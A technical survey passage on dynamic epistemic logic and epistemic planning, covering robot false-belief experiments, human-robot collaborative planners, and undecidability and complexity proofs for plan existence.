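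Liu and Wang's main result is a proof system that derives exactly the formulas that are always true under their definition. It resembles the proof system for distributed knowledge of facts. However, an axiom about cooperation that is central to earlier logics of group know-how fails here, because those logics allow a group only a single step.

### False beliefs on a robot

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) used DEL to let a robot track what people believe. They tested the robot with a version of the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. To pass, a child has to say that Sally believes the marble is still in the basket.

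In the robot's version, two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes. Two cameras beside a humanoid Pepper robot track faces, hands and markers on the objects. When someone puts a cube in a box, software turns this into an action and updates an epistemic state. Special atoms record who can see whom, and the update treats each action as hidden from everyone who can't see it. At the end of the Sally-Anne task, the state has two worlds. The cube is in box 2 in the actual world and in box 1 in the world Sally considers possible. To answer "Where does Sally believe the cube is?", the software looks for the box for which "Sally believes the cube is in this box" is true.

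Dissing and Bolander ran the task 25 times with 50 people who were unfamiliar with the robot. The robot identified the false belief every time, but in most runs participants had to repeat at least one action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast. The result therefore supports the robot's reasoning more than its perception.

They also designed a task with three people, A, B and C, and a cube in box 1:

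1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves the cube back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot correctly answered questions about these second-order beliefs without task-specific programming. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before. The model puts no limit on nesting, so the same method works for "A believes that B believes that C believes…".

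This robot keeps track of beliefs but does not plan. When someone says they have come for a certain cube, the robot follows a fixed rule and tells them where the cube is only if they don't already know. Dissing and Bolander also assume that the robot is never wrong. Their models don't cover tasks in which an announcement corrects someone's false belief, since the standard product update can't represent such a correction.

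### Planning with people

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) added a planner for implicitly coordinated policies. Its motivating example is a robot helping someone look for her glasses. A robot that follows the plan "find the glasses, then announce where they are" might tell her that they are in her hands. To avoid this, the robot has to recognise that she already knows where they are.

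In one test, a robot and a human each looked for their own cube. Four cubes were hidden in four closed boxes, and each agent could reach only two boxes. The goal was to establish common knowledge that both knew where their cubes were. Without common knowledge, one of them might keep acting after the other had already achieved the goal. The planner found a policy in which the robot looks into the boxes it can reach and tells the human only if it finds the human's cube. In a second test, the robot and the human had to reach their own targets on a small floor grid without communicating, and neither knew the other's target.

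During execution, the robot updates its epistemic state after every action it observes. If the policy gives it an action, it acts. It waits if, in every world it considers possible, the policy gives some other agent an action. Otherwise, for example after an unexpected move, it makes a new plan. Bolander and colleagues report demonstrations of the robot with people but report no success rates.

The planner requires S5, so, unlike the 2020 system, it can't represent false beliefs. It also can't find policies with loops, such as tossing a coin until it shows heads. Only one agent may act at a time, so the robot uses its lights to show the human when to move.

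People may also be worse at taking perspectives than these plans require. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* cites experiments showing that people can reason about other people's reasoning only to a limited depth, whereas standard epistemic logic assumes no limit. A plan that depends on a person working out what the robot knows about what they know could therefore fail even though it passes the formal test.

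Other planners address mistaken expectations directly. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023), team members may disagree about which plans are possible, for instance because only some of them know about an obstacle. The robot represents what each member believes, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, and decides during execution whether to adapt its own actions or explain the problem. *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) instead computes the robot's policy in advance. Depending on the situation, the robot answers a question, tells the human a fact, or acts where the human can see it and so rule out some possibilities. The evidence for this approach so far comes from preliminary experiments.

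## Why no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists

For every task so far, we could either find a plan or give a short argument that none exists. No algorithm can do this for all epistemic planning tasks. The proofs take a simple kind of machine that can carry out any computation and translate each such machine into a planning task whose plans imitate the machine's run. The task has a plan exactly when the machine eventually halts, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists could also decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

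No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs yes and halting if H outputs no. If we run D on its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

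Epistemic planning can simulate a machine for two reasons. First, an epistemic state can grow without limit, as it does when the generals exchange messages, so it can serve as memory. Second, whether a world satisfies a precondition about knowledge depends on the links leaving that world, so an event can select one part of a large state and change only that part.

### A machine with two counters

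Aucher and Bolander use two-counter machines. Such a machine has two counters, x and y, which hold natural numbers and start at 0. It follows a numbered list of instructions, starting at line 0. There are four kinds of instruction:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to the next line.
- Jump to a given line.
- If a counter is 0, jump to a given line. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to the next line.
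- Halt. Only the last line contains this instruction.

Two counters are enough for serious computation because one number can store several. For example, 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ stores a, b and c, and the machine can add 1 to b by tripling the number, using the other counter as scratch space. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

The current line number and the values of x and y describe the machine at any moment. The proof needs an epistemic state for each such triple, actions that simulate the instructions, and a goal that holds when the machine reaches its last line.

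### Numbers as chains of worlds

The simplest version of the proof has one agent and places no conditions on the agent's relation. It represents the number n as a chain of n + 1 worlds followed by an end world. Each world in the chain has a loop (a link to itself) and a link to the next world, while the end world has no links.

An epistemic state contains three chains, one for each number. The atom *line* is true throughout the first chain, *x* throughout the second and *y* throughout the third. A designated root world links to the first world of each chain. When the machine starts, all three numbers are 0, so each chain has two worlds and the state has seven.

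To edit a chain, an event has to find its end. Aucher and Bolander define path formulas for this purpose:

- γ₀ is K⊥. It is true only at an end world, where the agent considers no world possible.
- γₙ₊₁ is ¬K¬γₙ. It is true wherever the agent considers possible some world at which γₙ is true.

So γₙ is true at a world exactly when some path of n links leads from it to an end world. A path can go round a loop any number of times, so a world two links from the end satisfies γ₂, γ₃, γ₄ and so on, but not γ₀ or γ₁. The formula γₖ ∧ ¬γₖ₋₁ is true only at the world exactly k links from the end.

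The first world in the chain for n is n + 1 links from the end. Let φₖ be the formula ¬K¬(*line* ∧ γₖ₊₁ ∧ ¬γₖ). It is true at the root exactly when the machine is at line k.

### Events that edit a chain

Four events add 1 to x by lengthening its chain.

| Event | Where in the x chain can it happen? | Does it have a loop? | Which other event does it link to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | two or more links from the end | yes | e2 |
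| e2 | one link from the end | yes | e3 |
| e3 | one link from the end | yes | e4 |
| e4 | at the end | no | none |

Let w be the last world before the end. Both e2 and e3 can happen there, so the product update makes two copies of w. It links (w, e2) to (w, e3) because w has a loop and e2 links to e3. It makes one copy of every other world in the chain. The new chain therefore has one more looped world than the old one, as adding 1 requires.

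Aucher and Bolander's published model merges e1 and e2, so it has three events. In a chain that represents 1 or more, the merged event would also link the world before w directly to the second copy of w. The path to the end would then be no longer than before, so the counter would never get past 1. Keeping e1 and e2 separate prevents this shortcut. Bolander and colleagues also use four events when they present a later version of the proof.

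Subtracting 1 takes two events. The first has a loop and happens at every world two or more links from the end. It links to the second, which has no loop and happens at the world one link from the end. Neither event can happen at the old end, so that world disappears, and the world before it loses its loop and becomes the new end.

A jump from line k to line j replaces the chain for k with the chain for j. The event model has j + 1 looped events in a row, which can happen only at the first world of the old chain, followed by an event without a loop, which can happen only at the second world. The update makes j + 1 copies of the first world and one copy of the second, and together these form the new chain. A program has finitely many lines, so the task needs only finitely many such replacements.

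To leave a chain unchanged, a single looped event with that chain's atom as its precondition is enough.

We can now build an action for each instruction. Its designated event happens at the root and has precondition φₖ, so the action is applicable only when the machine is at line k. For each chain, the designated event links only to events that produce the first world of the new chain, because any other link could give the root a shortcut to a later world. If the action replaces a chain, the designated event links to the first of the j + 1 looped events. If the action shortens or keeps a chain, the designated event links to the only looped event. If the action lengthens a chain, e2 produces the first world when the old chain represents 0, and e1 produces it otherwise, so the designated event links to both e1 and e2 but not to e3 or e4.

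- **Add 1 to x.** Lengthen the *line* chain and the *x* chain, and keep the *y* chain.
- **Jump to line j.** Replace the *line* chain and keep the other two.
- **Test x.** This takes two actions. The one for x = 0 also requires the first world of the *x* chain to be one link from the end, and it makes the jump. The one for x > 0 requires the opposite. It lengthens the *line* chain and shortens the *x* chain.

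The instructions for y work the same way. None of the actions has postconditions, so the whole computation consists of changes in what the agent knows or believes.

If the last line has number T, the goal is φ_T. Until the goal holds, exactly one action is applicable at each step, and it produces the state for the machine's next configuration, ignoring worlds unreachable from the root. So the task has a plan if and only if the machine halts. Since this task can be computed for any given machine, an algorithm that decided whether a plan exists would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

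### A short run

Take the machine with three instructions:

- Line 0: add 1 to x.
- Line 1: add 1 to x.
- Line 2: halt.

The planning task has two actions, a₀ for line 0 and a₁ for line 1, and its goal is φ₂.

At the start, the *x* chain has a looped world u and an end world v. Since u is one link from the end, e2 and e3 can happen there, and e4 can happen at v. After a₀, the chain is therefore (u, e2), (u, e3), (v, e4), with loops on the first two worlds, and it represents 1. The *line* chain changes in the same way, so φ₀ is now false and φ₁ is true. This makes a₁ the only applicable action.

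In the new *x* chain, the first world is two links from the end, so only e1 can happen there. The second world is one link from the end, and the update copies it. The result has three looped worlds and an end world, so it represents 2.

| State | Line | x | y | Number of worlds | Applicable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | a₀ |
| after a₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | a₁ |
| after a₀, a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 | none |

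The first world of the *line* chain is now three links from the end, so φ₂ is true and "a₀, a₁" is a plan.

If we change line 1 to "jump to line 0", the machine keeps adding 1 to x and jumping back, and never halts. The *line* chain alternates between the chains for 0 and 1 while the *x* chain grows forever. Only one action is applicable at each step and φ₂ never becomes true, so the task has no plan.

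### Two agents who are never wrong

The agent in this proof is hardly realistic, because at an end world it considers nothing possible and so believes every formula, including contradictions. The proof therefore leaves open whether planning becomes decidable again when agents are reasonable.

The chains above cannot exist in S5, where every world has a loop and every link runs in both directions. With one agent, a row of linked worlds would also collapse into a single group, since any two worlds connected by a path would have a direct link. Aucher and Bolander solve both problems with a second agent. They replace each looped world of a chain with a block of three worlds, which we can call the entry, the middle and the exit. An extra atom r is true only at the entries. The agents, a and b, have these links:

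- Within a block, a cannot tell the entry from the middle, and b cannot tell the middle from the exit.
- Between blocks, a cannot tell an exit from the entry or the middle of the next block.

Because the links alternate between the agents, the blocks stay in a row. The atom r marks the direction of the row. At every exit except the last, agent a considers the next block's entry possible and so doesn't know that r is false. At the last exit, agent a knows that r is false, so K_a ¬r identifies the end of the chain, as γ₀ did before. From there, formulas with more knowledge operators identify the middle of the last block, its entry, the previous block's exit, and so on.

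The number n now takes n + 1 blocks, or 3(n + 1) worlds, without a separate end world. To add 1, the event model keeps every world except the last exit and adds one more copy of the last entry and three more of the last middle. These extra copies supply a new exit for the old last block and three worlds for a new block. They already have the right facts, because the new entry is a copy of an entry and r is false at the others. So this version doesn't need postconditions either.

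Planning is therefore undecidable for two or more agents, even if all their beliefs are true, they know exactly what they do and don't know, and no action changes a fact.

### When a single agent is enough

For one agent, whether plan existence is decidable depends on the conditions we place on the agent's relation. Aucher and Bolander settled six of the cases below, and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* adds KTB. The main result of the second paper is that plan existence is undecidable even when preconditions have modal depth 1 and there are no postconditions.

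| Logic | Conditions on the agent's relation | Can an algorithm decide if a plan exists for one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | no |
| KT | every world has a loop | no |
| K4 | two links in a row imply a direct link | no |
| KTB | loops, and links run both ways | no |
| S4 | loops, and two links in a row imply a direct link | no |
| K45 | as K4, plus negative introspection | yes |
| S5 | as S4, plus negative introspection | yes |

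Negative introspection means that an agent who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. In terms of links, if the agent considers both v and u possible from some world, then the agent also considers u possible from v.

In K4, by contrast, agents know what they know, so following an agent's link from one world to another can remove possibilities but never add them. The agent might consider ten worlds possible from the first world of a chain, nine from the second, eight from the third, and so on, so the chain can still store a number. Negative introspection rules out such losses, so in K45 an agent considers the same worlds possible from the actual world as from every world considered possible there.

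A K45 state with one designated world then amounts to the actual facts plus the set of fact assignments the agent considers possible. With n atoms there are at most 2ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ) such states up to bisimulation, or 8 × 256 = 2,048 for three atoms. A search that discards repeated states therefore terminates. Aucher and Bolander give the same argument in terms of formulas, using the fact that every formula is equivalent in K45 to one without nested knowledge operators.

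With two agents, negative introspection no longer makes the problem decidable, because each agent is introspective only about their own knowledge. The blocks store numbers in what a knows about b's knowledge of a's knowledge.

### Turing machines and cellular automata

The first proof, by Bolander and Andersen, simulates Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. Its rules have the form "in state q, on reading symbol c, write symbol d, move one cell left or right, and change to state q′".

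Bolander and Andersen represent the used part of the tape by a row of worlds, one for each cell, with links that alternate between two S5 agents, i and j. The world under the head also records the machine's state and which agent's link leads to the right. Each rule becomes two actions, one for each possible direction of the links. An action that moves the head to the right has four events:

- The first preserves the part of the tape that the rule doesn't affect.
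- The second writes the new symbol in the current cell and removes the head from it.
- The third places the head on the next cell and records the machine's new state.
- The fourth creates a blank cell under the head if the tape has no next cell.

The fourth event makes two copies of the current world, as in the two-counter proof, and postconditions turn one of them into the new cell.

The machine may halt far from the designated world, so the goal has to cover the whole row of worlds. The goal "It is not common knowledge that the machine has not halted" does this because common knowledge covers paths of any length. To avoid common knowledge, Bolander and Andersen add a third agent who cannot tell any of the worlds apart. They left open whether two agents are enough without common knowledge. Aucher and Bolander's proof shows that they are, and that postconditions are unnecessary too.

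Both constructions need more actions for larger machines, but plan existence can be undecidable even when the set of actions is small and fixed. *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2018) proves this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. Cellular automata suit DEL well because the product update also changes all worlds at once.

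The automaton has 18 symbols and can simulate any Turing machine. Five atoms are enough to encode the symbols, since 2⁵ = 32, and a sixth marks every other world to distinguish each cell's left neighbour from its right. One action with seven events performs a step of the automaton. Its central event computes the new symbols, while three events on each side extend the row by two worlds so that the computation never runs out of space.

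The automaton signals a halt by producing a certain pattern somewhere in the row. If the goal may mention common knowledge, this one action is enough. Otherwise, Lê Cong and colleagues add two actions that shift all symbols one cell to the left or right, so that a plan can bring the pattern to the designated world. Only the initial state varies between tasks, so no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists even for one fixed domain with two S5 agents, three actions and six atoms.

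*Turing Completeness of Finite, Epistemic Programs* (Klein and Rendsvig, 2017) instead simulates a Turing machine with only one atom, by repeating a single action without postconditions. The construction needs many agents because it represents the machine's state by which agent's link attaches the head to the tape.

| Proof | What the actions imitate | Agents | Do actions change facts? | What stays small |
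|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolander and Andersen | Turing machine | 3, or 2 with common knowledge in the goal | yes | number of agents |
| Aucher and Bolander | two-counter machine | 2, or 1 without negative introspection | no | number of agents |
| Klein and Rendsvig | Turing machine | 3 plus one for each machine state | no | 1 atom, 1 action |
| Lê Cong and colleagues | cellular automaton | 2 | yes | 6 atoms, 3 fixed actions, or 1 with common knowledge in the goal |

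Lê Cong and colleagues also consider infinite initial states that finite automata can describe. For these, two atoms and one public action are enough to make plan existence undecidable if the goal may include common knowledge. A public action has only one event, so it never adds a world. Undecidability therefore depends on unlimited room for the computation, which a finite initial state obtains by growing.

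### Is this only a worst case?

One could object that undecidability concerns artificial tasks, such as simulating a Turing machine, and that a planner for everyday tasks, such as organizing a birthday surprise, can ignore it.

Breadth-first search, which tries ever longer sequences of actions, finds a plan whenever one exists. There are finitely many sequences of each length, and each leads to a finite state in which the planner can check the goal, so the problem is semi-decidable. Bolander and Andersen remark that this can be enough in practice, since a planner inside a robot or program would usually have a time limit.

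But no algorithm can compute, in general, how high the limit on plan length has to be. Suppose we could compute, for every task, a number N such that any solvable task has a plan of at most N actions. An algorithm could then try every sequence up to that length and answer "no" if none worked. This would decide whether a plan exists, which is undecidable, so no such N is computable. Some short task descriptions must therefore have only extremely long plans. When a planner times out, there may be no plan, or there may be one just an action longer than those it tried.

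Adding a search for proofs that no plan exists would not make the problem decidable either. If a reliable proof system could prove this for every unsolvable task, we could search for a plan and a proof in parallel, and one search would always finish. Since no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists, every reliable proof system must fail to prove unsolvability for some unsolvable tasks.

Any correct algorithm will fail to decide some planning problems, but these need not be the ones we care about. Breadth-first search would run forever on the machine that jumps back to line 0, but anyone who reads the program can see that the machine never halts. The search would also run forever if the generals' goal were common knowledge of the attack, although a short argument has already shown that goal to be impossible.

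The generals' task is also easier than the machines because its preconditions and postconditions concern only facts, so no event can depend on where a chain ends. Bolander and colleagues show that for such actions an algorithm can decide whether a plan exists, provided the goal does not involve common knowledge.

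## Limiting the depth of knowledge in action conditions

In Aucher and Bolander's simulation of counter machines, the preconditions about knowledge become deeper as the program gets longer. One way to look for decidable planning problems is therefore to limit the depth of preconditions and postconditions.

Bolander and colleagues (2020) write T(m,n) for the class of planning tasks whose preconditions have modal depth at most m and whose postconditions have modal depth at most n. If n is −1, actions have no postconditions, so they never change facts. The goal may have any depth. The table shows what is known for tasks with several agents.

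| Preconditions | No postconditions | Postconditions about facts only | Postconditions of depth 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| About facts only | T(0,−1): PSPACE-complete | T(0,0): decidable | T(0,1) and beyond: undecidable |
| Depth 1 | T(1,−1): undecidable | T(1,0): undecidable | undecidable |
| Depth 2 or more | T(2,−1) and beyond: undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The generals' task is in T(0,0). Private announcements of a fact need only T(0,−1). The number puzzle is in T(1,−1), because Anne and Bill announce whether they know something. The action "adjust" turns the coin over if Anne knows that it shows tails. It has a precondition about knowledge and changes a fact, so tasks that use it need at least T(1,0).

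### Storing inner knowledge in extra atoms

If actions may change facts, conditions of depth 1 can simulate conditions of any greater depth. Bolander and colleagues prove this by translating every planning task into T(0,1), where preconditions concern only facts and postconditions have depth at most 1.

Suppose an action has the precondition K_A K_B p, that Anne knows that Bill knows p. We add two atoms, u and v, and replace the action with a short sequence:

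1. A public action sets u := K_B p in every world.
2. A second public action sets v := K_A u in every world.
3. A copy of the original action follows, with the precondition v instead of K_A K_B p.

The first two actions have a single event that can happen in every world, so they remove no worlds and no links. After the first, u is true exactly where Bill knows p, so "Anne knows u" has depth 1 but the same truth value as "Anne knows that Bill knows p". The same method works for deeper formulas, but each further level of nesting needs one more storing action.

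The planner must not insert other actions halfway through such a sequence, so an additional action at the start sets an atom that records which original action is under way, and further atoms enforce the order of the steps. The last step resets all the new atoms, and the new goal requires every sequence that was started to be finished. If the original conditions have depth at most d, each action becomes d + 2 actions, so a plan with ten actions and conditions of depth 2 becomes a plan with forty actions.

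A second translation moves knowledge from postconditions into preconditions. Suppose an action includes the assignment p := K_B q. We first carry out an action with two events that no agent can tell apart. One has precondition K_B q and makes a new atom u true, and the other has precondition ¬K_B q and makes u false. Exactly one of them can happen in each world, so the state keeps the same worlds and accessibility relations, and u is true exactly where K_B q holds. The original action can then use p := u instead.

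Storing ten such values in a single action would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events, one for each combination. Ten separate actions with two events each can store the same values, so the translation takes only polynomial time. If we apply it to a task already in T(0,1), the result is in T(1,0).

Every epistemic planning task therefore has an equivalent task in T(0,1) and another in T(1,0). Since plan existence is undecidable in general, it is also undecidable for both classes. Bolander and Andersen's original proof with Turing machines already covered T(1,0). The cellular automaton of Lê Cong and colleagues uses postconditions of depth 1, and the second translation turns it into a task in T(1,0) that still needs only two S5 agents.

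Both translations depend on actions that change facts, because they have to write to the new atoms. They therefore leave open what happens when actions have no postconditions.

### How an action finds the end of a chain

An example from Bolander shows what a precondition of depth 1 adds. After the generals' third message, the epistemic state is a chain of five worlds. The attack d is true in the first four and false in the fifth, and the last link belongs to general b. Messages can only make the chain longer. The following action makes it shorter:

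- The first event has precondition K_b d and changes nothing.
- The second event has the precondition that d is true but b considers it possible that d is false. It makes d false.

Neither general can tell the events apart. The first event can happen in the first three worlds and the second only in the fourth. Neither event can happen in the fifth world, so that world disappears. The fourth becomes the new end of the chain, where d is false.

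An action in T(0,0) cannot do this. In the second, third and fourth worlds, d is true and the messenger is gone, so a precondition about facts has the same truth value in all three. Once actions can lengthen a chain, find its end and shorten it, the chain can serve as a counter.

### Why planning with factual conditions is decidable

Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu proved in 2013 that plan existence is decidable for T(0,0). Bolander and colleagues present a later proof by Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat, which constructs a finite automaton that accepts exactly the plans for a given task.

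Each world in a later state corresponds to a history, which consists of an initial world followed by the events that have happened there. In T(0,0), whether an event can happen next depends only on the current facts. A finite automaton can therefore read a history one letter at a time, keep track of the facts, and reject the history if an event was impossible. It needs at most one state for each combination of facts, plus a start state.

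Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with two atoms, p and q, and one agent, a. The initial state has two worlds that a cannot tell apart. Only p is true in w0, the actual world, and only q is true in w1. There are two events, which a cannot tell apart either:

- f0 requires p. It makes p false and q true.
- f1 requires that p is false and q is true. It makes p true and q false.

The planner can choose either event, so each counts as a separate action. Besides its start state, the automaton for histories needs only two states, "only p is true" and "only q is true". Reading w0 leads to the first and reading w1 to the second. Reading f0 then leads from the first to the second, and reading f1 leads back. The only histories that start in the actual world are therefore w0, w0 f0, w0 f0 f1, w0 f0 f1 f0, and so on.

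If the goal is q, the automaton for plans accepts the histories that start with w0 and end with only q true. The plans are "f0", "f0, f1, f0" and every longer alternating sequence that starts and ends with f0.

Now let the goal be K_a q. We need to know which histories a considers possible. Under the product update, a's relation links two histories exactly when they have the same length and a's relation links their letters position by position. An automaton that reads two histories side by side can check this. We then construct the automaton for the goal in four steps:

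1. Construct an automaton for the histories after which q is false.
2. Construct an automaton for pairs of histories (h, h′) such that a considers h′ possible from h and q is false after h′.
3. Drop h′ from the pairs. The resulting automaton accepts h if a suitable h′ exists, which it can guess letter by letter. It accepts exactly the histories after which a considers it possible that q is false.
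4. Take all other histories. These are the ones after which a knows q.

In the example, the history w0 f0 ends with q true, but agent a also considers w1 f1 possible, which ends with q false. The same happens at every length, because the histories from w0 and w1 always end with opposite values of q. The automaton for K_a q therefore accepts no history, and the algorithm reports that no plan exists. A breadth-first search that did not compare states would run forever on this task.

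We can repeat the four steps for each further knowledge operator in the goal. Common knowledge would require infinitely many repetitions, so this proof doesn't cover it. We can also use the finished automaton to check whether there are infinitely many plans and to find the shortest plan or, if events have costs, the one with the lowest total cost.

The fourth step makes the method slow because finding the histories that an automaton with guesses rejects generally requires converting it into one without guesses, which can turn k states into 2ᵏ. For goals of depth d, Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber's *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015) credits Maubert with an upper bound of (d+1)-fold exponential time, the same as for the controller's games. A goal like K_a q takes at most doubly exponential time, and a goal like K_a K_b q at most triply exponential time. Under this bound,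 no fixed number of exponentials covers all goals. The problem is PSPACE-hard because T(0,0) includes classical planning.

The generals' states grow forever, but the automaton only has to track d and the messenger's position. T(0,0) is decidable, but it excludes every action that depends on what someone knows. For example, nobody can truthfully announce "I don't know your number", and the parent cannot phone the post office if one possible answer is "I don't know".

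### When order and repetition stop mattering

In T(0,−1), actions have preconditions about facts and change no facts. An event that can happen in a world at the start can therefore happen there at any later time. Löwe and colleagues showed that such actions commute, meaning that the resulting state satisfies the same formulas whatever their order. For example, we announced p privately to agent 0 and then to agent 1, but we could have started with agent 1. We can therefore describe a plan by how many times it uses each action.

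Repeating an action can change what agents know. Suppose p and q are both true but neither Anne nor Bill knows anything about them. Bill reads a note that truthfully says either "p" or "q", and Anne sees him read it but cannot see what it says. Afterwards she knows that he doesn't know both facts. If he then reads a second note of the same kind, she considers it possible that the notes were different and that he now knows both. A third note changes nothing, because she still considers it possible that he has learned only p, only q, or both.

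Tomasz Sadzik proved in 2006 that every such action eventually reaches this point for formulas of a given depth. If an action has k events and the goal has depth d, using the action more than kᵈ times makes no difference to the goal. For the notes and a goal of depth 2, the limit is four uses, although two are enough.

Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber lower the limit by counting paths through the event model. A private announcement has two events, so Sadzik's limit for a goal of depth 10 is 1,024. Any path through the event model stays at the announcement for some number of steps, then moves to *skip* and remains there. There are only eleven such paths of length 10, so the new limit is eleven. Even this is higher than necessary, since repeating a private announcement of the same fact to the same agents has no effect.

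A planner can now guess how often to use each action, up to the limit, and check whether the goal holds. Since these counts can be exponentially large, the resulting state may be far too big to store. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber's algorithm therefore uses exponential memory. *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber, 2016) reduces this to polynomial memory with a procedure that never writes out the whole state. It represents each world by a tuple of binary numbers, which is short even if the plan is exponentially long.

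The problem is also PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber prove this with the same kind of alternating formulas as in the games against an opponent. Their initial state is a chain of worlds, and the action for each variable splits the chain in two from a certain point on. With n variables, this gives a tree with 2ⁿ branches, one for each truth assignment. In the goal, "the agent considers possible" stands for "there is", and "the agent knows" stands for "for all". The same construction proves that even checking a given plan is PSPACE-hard, because the plan can lead to an exponentially large state.

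The shape of the event models also affects complexity. Planning is NP-complete if each model is a single event, or a chain in which every event links only to the next and the last may link to itself. The simplest case is a public announcement of a fact. Suppose an agent considers several worlds possible, one in which only p₁ is true, one in which only p₂ is true, and so on. Announcing ¬pᵢ removes the world in which pᵢ is true, so by choosing announcements, the planner chooses which atoms the agent still considers possibly true. Making this choice is as hard as finding truth values that satisfy an arbitrary propositional formula, a standard NP-complete problem.

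### Adding announcements about knowledge

Planning is decidable if all actions are public announcements, even announcements about knowledge, and also if all actions are from T(0,0). But Bolander and colleagues prove that it becomes undecidable if tasks may contain both kinds of action, even if the announcements have depth 1.

They show that such tasks can simulate every task in T(1,0). Suppose an action in T(1,0) has the precondition K_a p. Three steps replace it:

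1. A factual action makes two copies of every world. A new atom u is true in one copy and false in the other, as a guess about whether K_a p is true there.
2. A public announcement that u has the same truth value as K_a p removes every copy with a wrong guess.
3. A copy of the original action follows, with the precondition u.

The announcement changes no facts, so it cannot set an atom to record that it has happened. Bolander and colleagues instead enforce the order of the steps by adding an agent and some marked worlds that only this agent considers possible.

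The simulation needs factual actions to make a state grow without limit and announcements to make what happens depend on knowledge, because factual actions cannot depend on knowledge and announcements can only remove worlds. Adding honest public statements such as "I know that you know" to the example of the generals' unreliable messenger therefore takes it outside the class for which the automaton method works.

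### Depth 2 without changes of fact

The remaining classes have preconditions about knowledge but no postconditions. Aucher and Bolander's proof uses actions of this kind, but it doesn't limit the depth of their preconditions. For example, checking that the machine is at line 50 requires a formula of depth 53.

Charrier and colleagues proved that depth 2 is enough. In their version, each line of the program has its own atom and its own world, and only the current line's world links to a further world, where the agent considers nothing possible. The depth-2 formula "the agent considers possible a world where it considers nothing possible" therefore identifies the current line. A jump removes this extra world from the old line and creates one for the new line by copying. Each counter is still a chain, but the world at its end now has its own atom, so an event precondition of depth 1 can identify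 the neighbouring world.

### The proof for depth 1

In April 2026, Antonis Achilleos proved in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that no algorithm decides plan existence for T(1,−1). Bolander and colleagues had listed T(1,−1) in 2020 as the only class whose status was unknown, and other older sources also call it open.

The earlier proofs do not carry over, because an action without postconditions never makes an agent forget a fact. With finitely many atoms, the agents' knowledge of the facts in the designated world can therefore change only a limited number of times. But a machine that keeps returning to the same line must keep changing its line number, so a depth-1 precondition at the designated world cannot track that number.

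Achilleos therefore uses Post's Correspondence Problem, which needs only two stages. We have a finite set of blocks, each with an upper and a lower string of 0s and 1s, and can use every block as often as we like. The question is whether some non-empty sequence of blocks produces the same string above and below. For example, let block 1 have 0 above and 01 below, and let block 2 have 10 above and 0 below. The sequence "block 1, block 2" produces 010 in both rows. Block 1 alone has no solution, since the lower string is always longer. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every set of blocks.

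In the planning task, the designated world links to the start of each of two branches, one for each string. Each symbol in a string has its own world. During the first stage, each branch ends in a store, a pair of worlds (one for 0 and one for 1) that link to each other and to themselves.

Each block has one action. To add 01 to a branch, one event copies the 0 from the store, a second copies the 1, and a third copies the entire store. The links between the events order the copies, so the old end of the branch leads to the new 0, then the new 1, then the new store. Because the store already contains both symbols, no event has to change a fact.

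The events must distinguish the store from the rest of the branch, so the worlds in the store link to a marker world, unlike those in the finished part of the branch. The last world before the store links to a different marker. Checking for a direct link to a marker requires a precondition of depth 1.

Another marker, linked to the designated world, shows that the first stage is still under way. A switching action, applicable only after the planner has added at least one block, removes this marker and both stores. The agent then knows that the first stage is over, and no later action can undo this knowledge, so the planner can never add another block.

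The second stage has two further actions, "remove 0" and "remove 1". Each deletes the last world of both branches if both worlds have the right symbol. If a branch is empty or ends in the wrong symbol, its last world stays but loses its link to a marker that means "not failed". No action can restore this link. The goal is to empty both branches without a failure.

For the two blocks above, the following plan works:

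| Action | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| add block 1 | 0 | 01 |
| add block 2 | 010 | 010 |
| switch to the second stage | 010 | 010 |
| remove 0 | 01 | 01 |
| remove 1 | 0 | 0 |
| remove 0 | empty | empty |

If the planner switches after adding only block 1, the branches end in different symbols, so removing either one causes a permanent failure. In general, the planning task has a plan exactly when the blocks have a solution. An algorithm for T(1,−1) would therefore solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

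This version has a single agent and no conditions on the agent's relation. With two or more agents, the result holds under all the usual conditions, including S5. In that case, the proof alternates the links of two agents along each branch and puts a separator between neighbouring symbols. The separators give the branch a direction even though every link runs both ways. The planner has to remove the separators as well.

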